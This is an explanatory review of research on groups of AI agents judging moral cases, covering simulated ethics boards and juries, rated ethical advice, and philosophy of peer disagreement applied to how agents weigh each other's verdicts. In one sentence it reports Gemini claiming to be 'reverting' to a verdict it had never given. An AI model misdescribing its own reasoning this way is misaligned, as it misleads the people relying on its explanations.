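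The later improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Mugu and colleagues kept adjusting the prompts on the same 44 cases until they could not reduce the differences any further. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs non-urgent surgery. Gemini first answered that the surgeon could operate. The researchers then changed the question to whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", which pointed Gemini to the consideration it had missed, and it answered no.

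In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, physicians agreed with one another less often than models did. Three older models answered 1,248 difficult questions that they had generated themselves, and 12 physicians each answered a random tenth of them. Two models agreed 76.8% of the time, two physicians 55.9%, and a physician and a model 57.9%, about as often as two physicians. But the physicians gave only about 1,500 answers in total, so most questions had just one or two human answers and no panel verdict for the models to match. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* tested later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 60 dilemmas, but compared them only with one another.

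Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror*, simulated a research ethics board. Six agents, in roles including lawyer, medical expert and representative of society, first list their concerns separately. Each then debates its concerns with an agent playing the lead researcher and decides whether the answers are good enough. A non-voting secretary writes the report and records any remaining differences. The reviewers therefore debate mostly with the researcher under review rather than with each other.

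Records of real boards' deliberations aren't public, so senior ethics experts wrote ten realistic proposals for the test. Ethics experts compared Mirror's reports side by side with those of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, each working alone, and commented on the issues each had found and how useful its advice was. No human board reviewed the proposals.

Ding and colleagues write that this comparison isolates the effect of multi-agent deliberation, but Mirror also uses a model they trained on about 41,000 ethics questions. When the model answered without reasoning first, that training raised its score on a test of similar questions from 65% to 76%. Any advantage in the reports could come from the training, the checklist of ten ethical topics or the discussion. Running the trained model alone with the same checklist would help separate these effects.

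*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes the two ventilator panels from the Uehiro Oxford Institute in more detail. All the agents ran on OpenAI's o3. The second panel replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian and a legal adviser, and the four agents common to both panels ended with different positions than in the first. Zohny attributes this to the new members, who drew attention to legal risk and public trust. But he ran each panel only once, and the answers were partly random, so some positions might have changed even with the same members. He did not compare the panels with a human committee.

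The jury studies compare AI groups with human ones less directly. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) simulated individual jurors but not their deliberation. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) did simulate deliberation, but its standard was the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a lone dissenter wins over the other eleven jurors. The AI juries most often ended without a verdict. Every run had a recognisable dissenter, but the others didn't change sides in response. Only Llama 4 Scout's juries reached a verdict, which is one reason the study calls that model the most "human-like". A screenplay is a poor guide to how often real jurors change their minds. Still, these juries often failed to agree while the groups in DEBATE converged quickly, which suggests that AI groups don't have one consistent fault that developers could correct for.

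### Better advice or better-liked advice?

When researchers have no human panel for comparison, they often ask people to rate the AI's answers, as Ding and colleagues did. High ratings don't show that a verdict is correct. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o, a single model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas in an early version of the study. The raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

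"Correct" here means that the advice seemed correct to the raters. If GPT-4o and Appiah gave opposite advice, the ratings would show which advice people preferred, perhaps because it was clearly written or spared them an uncomfortable duty. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that style has this effect, in reply to a similar study by Aharoni and colleagues. One remedy is to make the styles alike. The pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, then asked people to compare the two for usefulness. This makes the ratings a better measure of content, but they still measure how good the advice seems to raters, not whether it is correct.

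The same problem would affect a group of agents. Discussion could make a verdict more polished and considerate without making it more justified, and raters might score it higher for its polish.

### What a matching verdict leaves out

A hospital might have good reasons to keep its ethics committee even if a group of agents gave the same verdict in every case. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, object that staff who followed a program's advice couldn't properly explain and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. A full transcript of the agents' discussion doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because agents can be wrong about what led them to a verdict, as when Gemini claimed to be "reverting" to one it had never given. The agents also can't take responsibility if their advice harms someone, whereas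 a patient's family can complain about a committee and its members can face consequences.

Human committee members also bring experience that a role description doesn't supply. Ding and colleagues based their simulated board on Chinese rules that require members from outside the institution and ask for attention to gender diversity. Mirror fills the outside seat with an agent called the Social Representative and assigns each expert agent a gender at random. A role can change a model's output, but a disabled committee member may know from her own hospital stays how staff apply a ventilator policy. She would also be subject to the policy, which may give other disabled patients more reason to accept her vote.

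Defenders of AI groups can reply that human panels are inconsistent and conformist too. The physicians who agreed only 55.9% of the time are evidence of inconsistency. On conformity, *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) recorded people's verdicts on 135 Reddit disputes before and after a treatment based on the forum's verdicts, and found that controversy and group certainty together shaped people's judgements. Human verdicts are therefore a doubtful standard for grading AI groups. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of simulated clinical meetings, accordingly treats the doctors' decision in each published case as one team's choice and has clinicians grade the rulings without knowing which system produced them.

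The reply weakens the claim that human panels judge better, but not the claim that they are answerable for their judgements. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* likewise distinguishes the challenge of justifying a moral view from that of establishing the political legitimacy of acting on it. A committee may have the authority to decide a case and still decide it badly. Human conformity is also not a reason to prefer AI groups, since they conform as well.

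One practical advantage of AI groups is that researchers can repeat a meeting with different members. Zohny points out that a human committee normally considers a case with only one mix of perspectives. A hospital could run an AI panel many times with different memberships, note which arguments changed the outcome, and give those arguments to its committee. Committee members should record their own verdicts before reading the arguments, so that the hospital can tell how far they followed the AI panel.

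## When an agent should defer to an equal on a moral question

Philosophers call someone who is as well placed as you to judge a question your *epistemic peer*. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) says that you count someone as a peer if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken if you disagree.

Agents with equal standing aren't necessarily peers in this sense, because the rules can give two agents one vote each even when one is far more reliable. The definition also assumes that agents can be mistaken about the question. Elga uses abortion as an example, but invites readers who think moral claims aren't factual to substitute a heated factual dispute.

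### Giving a peer equal weight

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in his head that they owe $43 each, and another gets $45. In their past disagreements, the two have been right equally often, and neither is unusually tired or confident tonight. Christensen concludes that both should treat the two answers as about equally likely.

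Elga defends the general principle, the *equal weight view*, with this argument:

1. Before judging a case, you think that you and your peer are equally likely to be mistaken if you disagree.
2. Suppose that whenever you do disagree, you may be 70% confident that you are the one who is right.
3. After 100 disagreements, you could then conclude that you had been right in about 70 of them and were the better judge, without having checked a single answer.
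4. That is absurd, because a disagreement alone is no evidence of who made the mistake.
5. So you should be only 50% confident that you are right.

Elga argues that you shouldn't give your own judgement less weight than a peer's. So on the equal weight view, an agent that disagrees with one peer should become less certain, not switch to the peer's verdict. But Elga accepts that if 99 peers have judged a question independently, their opinions should far outweigh your own.

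You may still discount a peer's answer for a reason that doesn't depend on the reasoning in dispute. Christensen thinks that if the friend had announced shares of $450, more than the whole bill, the others could dismiss her answer, because she evidently skipped a simple and very reliable check that rules it out. But they can't argue that she must be wrong because the answer is $43. Similarly, an agent could discount a peer for confusing the two people in a dispute, but not merely for reaching a different verdict.

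Elga argues that the equal weight view lets people keep their convictions on moral questions such as abortion, even though thoughtful people disagree about them. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Ann thinks that Beth is also wrong about related questions, such as whether humans have souls and how much rights matter. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to judge it as well as she does. Beth therefore isn't Ann's peer on this question, however intelligent she is, and Ann doesn't have to give their opinions equal weight.

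A critic could object that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is correct about souls and rights either. Elga replies that if Ann set aside her views on all of these related questions, she would have too little left to form any opinion of Beth's moral judgement. She would then get no definite guidance from the equal weight view.

In practice, Elga writes, people should defer most to advisers who share their views on closely related issues. This is awkward for AI agents, because a copy of the same model shares nearly all of an agent's views. That copy would count as the clearest peer, but it is also the most likely to make the same mistakes. Elga notes that a version of the view for many peers would have to consider how independently they reached their conclusions. In a group of copies, this independence matters more than how many views the agents share.

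### Letting the original reasons count

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view in favour of what he calls the *total evidence view*. His main argument is:

1. What you should believe depends on all the evidence you have.
2. After a disagreement, you have the original evidence as well as the fact that you and your peer responded to it differently.
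3. On the equal weight view, the two opinions alone determine what you should believe.
4. So the equal weight view wrongly ignores the original evidence.

This is probably the strongest objection to equal weight. Kelly illustrates it with two peers whose evidence supports a probability of only 0.3 for some claim. Both misjudge it, one settling on 0.7 and the other on 0.9, and they then split the difference at 0.8. On the equal weight view, it is now reasonable for both to believe 0.8, although both misread the evidence. By the same reasoning, two agents that had each blamed the wrong person in a dispute could make their verdict reasonable just by telling each other what they had concluded.

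Kelly thinks it matters which peer judged the evidence correctly. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, and one peer has a credence of 0.2 while the other has 0.8. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly allows that even the first peer may have to move a little, but finds it implausible that both should move equally far.

The main difficulty for Kelly is that neither peer can tell which of them judged correctly, since both think they did. Christensen criticised an earlier version of Kelly's position, on which the person who was right need not adjust their belief at all. He imagines that 17 expert calculators all get $45 and one ordinary diner gets $43. The diner would be grossly irrational to remain just as confident, even if $43 were right. The total evidence view can presumably handle this case, because 17 expert opinions are a lot of evidence.

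With a single peer, an agent still has to consult the judgement in dispute to follow the advice "move less if you read the case correctly", and an agent that had misread the case would apply the advice just as confidently. A defender of Kelly could reply that a theory can describe which beliefs are justified even if people can't always tell whether theirs are. That is reasonable for a theory of justification, but it gives a developer little to put in a prompt.

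The equal weight view also undermines itself. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that some epistemic peers reject the view, so anyone who accepts it must become less confident in it.

The two sides also disagree about whether the same evidence can support more than one opinion. Kelly argues that the equal weight view depends on the claim that every body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence, which he thinks is false. Moral disputes seem to support him, because two agents can agree on all the facts and differ only in how much they value honesty compared with kindness, and both weightings may seem reasonable.

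Christensen thinks this tolerance is hard to maintain when a decision has serious consequences. He imagines two doctors who have studied the same patient. One gives a diagnosis a probability of 65% because it is simpler, and the other gives it 35% because the alternative fits the data better. If the first doctor's diagnosis is right, the best treatment is excruciatingly painful. Christensen argues that she can't admit that her colleague's opinion is equally well supported and still order the painful treatment based on her own. She should either find fault with the colleague's reasoning or become less confident. An agent faces the same choice when its verdict could lead to someone losing a job or being denied medical treatment.

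### Combining 0.9 and 0.3

Suppose one agent gives a probability of 0.9 that someone acted wrongly, and a peer gives 0.3. Averaging yields 0.6. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose multiplying the odds instead. For probabilities p and q, the result is

pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79

This makes sense if both agents would have said 0.5 before seeing any evidence. The first agent's evidence favours "wrong" by 9 to 1, and the second's favours "not wrong" by 7 to 3. Together they favour "wrong" by 27 to 7. The result is closer to 0.9 than to 0.3 because the first agent's evidence is stronger.

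Easwaran and colleagues first present the rule of multiplying odds for peers who have completely independent evidence and are equally reliable at interpreting it. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes a result that helps explain why the rule fits such peers. For opinions about objective chances, multiplying the odds in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own. The rule would suit two agents that had each interviewed a different witness. Averaging fits better when both agents have read the same text and differ only in their judgement of it, as in most of the experiments on moral disputes.

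But sharing a text doesn't always rule out multiplying. In another of Christensen's examples, which Easwaran and colleagues discuss, a doctor is 97% confident that she has calculated the right dose of a drug, and a colleague who worked it out separately is 96% confident in the same dose. Averaging would slightly lower the first doctor's confidence, even though her colleague has just confirmed her answer. Multiplying raises it to 99.9%. Her confidence should clearly rise, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. But 99.9% would be too high if both doctors might have relied on the same faulty record.

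The result also depends on the starting point. If both agents had begun at 0.8 because people in such disputes are usually in the wrong, multiplying their odds would count that assumption twice. Dividing the combined odds of 27/7 by 4, the odds equivalent of 0.8, corrects for this and gives a probability of about 0.49. The same two opinions can therefore support 0.6, 0.79 or 0.49, depending on the evidence and starting assumptions behind them.

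Averaging has the further drawback that, in a round-robin discussion, the result depends on the order of the speakers. An agent that split the difference with each speaker in turn would give the most weight to whoever spoke last. Easwaran and colleagues give an example with three peers whose opinions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. If the first peer averages with the second and then with the third, she ends at 0.6. In the opposite order, she ends at 0.525, and if she averages all three at once, at 0.533. Multiplying the odds gives about 0.63 in any order.

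Neither rule makes agreement between copies of a model very informative, because copies share many of their errors. If two copies both give a probability of 0.9 after reading the same post, the right figure is probably not far above 0.9, whereas multiplying their odds gives about 0.99.

If an agent gives 0.9 on a moral question and a copy of it gives 0.3, the agent mainly learns that its own answer was unstable. Averaging several copies' answers would give a better estimate of the model's usual view, including its usual mistakes. A different model's 0.3 could be more informative because that model may not share those mistakes. The agent would still need some reason to think the other model is about as reliable, and models from different companies also share many errors.

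### Is moral deference different?

Most people would take a doctor's word about a drug. But many would find it odd if someone gave up meat only because a friend said eating it was wrong, without seeing why, even if the friend was right.

Sarah McGrath wrote *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) and later used the oddness of such deference to challenge moral realists, who believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If such facts exist, some people are presumably better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem as normal as deferring to a doctor. Realists therefore need to explain why moral deference seems odd.

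Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses several possible explanations. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or people can't pass it on by simply telling one another. Relying on others might also damage a person's character. The explanation most closely associated with Hills herself concerns *moral understanding*:

1. People should aim to understand why an act is right or wrong. This includes being able to explain the verdict, follow other people's explanations and draw conclusions about further cases.
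2. Taking someone's word for a verdict doesn't provide that understanding.
3. So people have a reason to work out moral questions for themselves instead of relying on testimony.

According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and McGrath both argue that deferring is incompatible with morally worthy action. A shopkeeper who gives honest change only because someone told him to does the right thing but deserves little credit for it.

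Paulina Sliwa, who thinks moral testimony is much like any other testimony, disputes the first premise's account of understanding. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), she argues that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong. She objects that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow and can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much. If Sliwa is right, Hills can't easily dismiss testimony for providing "only" knowledge, because moral understanding is the ability to gain that knowledge.

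*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives at best knowledge without understanding, but denies that Hills's conclusion follows. Relying on testimony may be less than ideal, but ignoring reliable advice doesn't bring understanding either. The philosopher David Enoch adds that people have a duty to reduce their risk of wronging others, which can be a strong reason to defer. This seems right when a mistake would harm someone else, because a person who insists on working everything out alone is then risking that harm to protect their own moral development.

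*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes that moral deference seems suspicious for the same reason that deferring to a peer on any subject does. If so, moral questions need no special rule, but an agent still shouldn't simply adopt an equal's verdict.

The arguments about virtue and moral worth apply to language models only if models can have a moral character, which is doubtful. Understanding still matters in practice, because an agent that adopts a verdict without the reasons for it can't honestly explain it to the person who asked, and may judge the next similar case differently. Users therefore need a model to have the abilities on Hills's list, whether or not it has a moral character.

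### Accepting a verdict without believing it

An agent can accept the group's decision while still disagreeing with its peers. Easwaran and colleagues distinguish revising your own opinion from finding one that represents the whole group, for instance when the group has to decide on an investment. A group can form such an opinion without any member changing their mind.

Suppose three agents are advising the ambulance crew about David, the man with chest pain who refuses treatment. One gives a probability of 0.9 that taking him to hospital would be wrong, but the other two vote to take him. The first agent can accept "take him" as the group's answer and still report 0.9. It accepts the answer because the group needs a single answer and chose this one by a fair rule, but it should change its probability only if it has evidence that it misjudged the case.

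An agent can have one of these reasons without the other. If it learns that the other two are copies that both overlooked David's clear state of mind, their votes give it little reason to change its belief, but the votes still count under the rules. If it hears a convincing argument after the vote, it should change its belief even though the result stands.

This may also explain why people in the experiments on sacrificial dilemmas agreed to a more utilitarian group verdict without adopting it in private. They may have gone along with the group so that it could reach a decision, without pretending to be convinced.

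An agent need not always accept the group's verdict. If it is 55% sure the group is wrong about a holiday dispute, it has little reason to obstruct the decision. If it thinks the group is about to authorise serious harm, it might reasonably refuse and ask for a human to review the case. The equal weight and total evidence views don't settle when to refuse, because they concern what to believe. A ballot could at least separate the two questions by having each agent record its own verdict and then whether it accepts the group's.

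### What a well-behaved agent would do

The agent should state its verdict, confidence and reasons before it reads anyone else's. The argument for equal weight applies to judgements that peers have reached for themselves, and an agent that has already copied a peer adds nothing for others to weigh. If every agent relied on the group's pooled opinion instead of thinking the question through, the group would have no considered opinions to pool. Elga mentions this as a free-rider problem that may tempt people who can rely on the group.

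The agent should then consider the other agents' arguments on their merits. Elga, Kelly and Hills could all support this. If a peer points out that David knows what day it is and why the ambulance has come, the agent can check this against the case and use it in its own reasoning.

When a peer gives only a verdict, the agent should weigh it by how reliable the peer is and how likely the peer is to make different mistakes from the agent's own. If a different model answered privately and disagrees, the agent has good reason to recheck the case. If five copies of the agent agree with it, it should become only slightly more confident. Models in the conformity tests were swayed by peers from their own group, but an agent should give group membership weight only if it is evidence of reliability.

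If the agent still disagrees after all this, it should say so and keep its dissent and reasons on record. If it has changed its mind, it should record its first verdict and the reason for the change.

The theories give different advice when agents have no more arguments to exchange and still disagree. Suppose an agent rechecks the case and stays at 0.9, while an equally reliable peer that read the same text stays at 0.3. The table applies each theory to this example.

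| Theory | Where the agent should end up |
|---|---|
| Equal weight | About 0.6 |
| Total evidence, if the case really supports 0.9 | Between 0.6 and 0.9 |
| Total evidence, if the case really supports 0.3 | Below 0.6 |
| Hills's case against relying on moral testimony | Near 0.9, unless it comes to understand why the act might not be wrong |

If the agent can report only "wrong" or "not wrong", its answer would stay the same on every row except possibly the third. The theories mostly disagree about how confident the agent should be, and a vote on labels doesn't record confidence. A developer who wants agents to respond sensibly to their peers should therefore ask for probabilities as well as verdicts, so that an agent can give some weight to an equal's opinion without adopting it.
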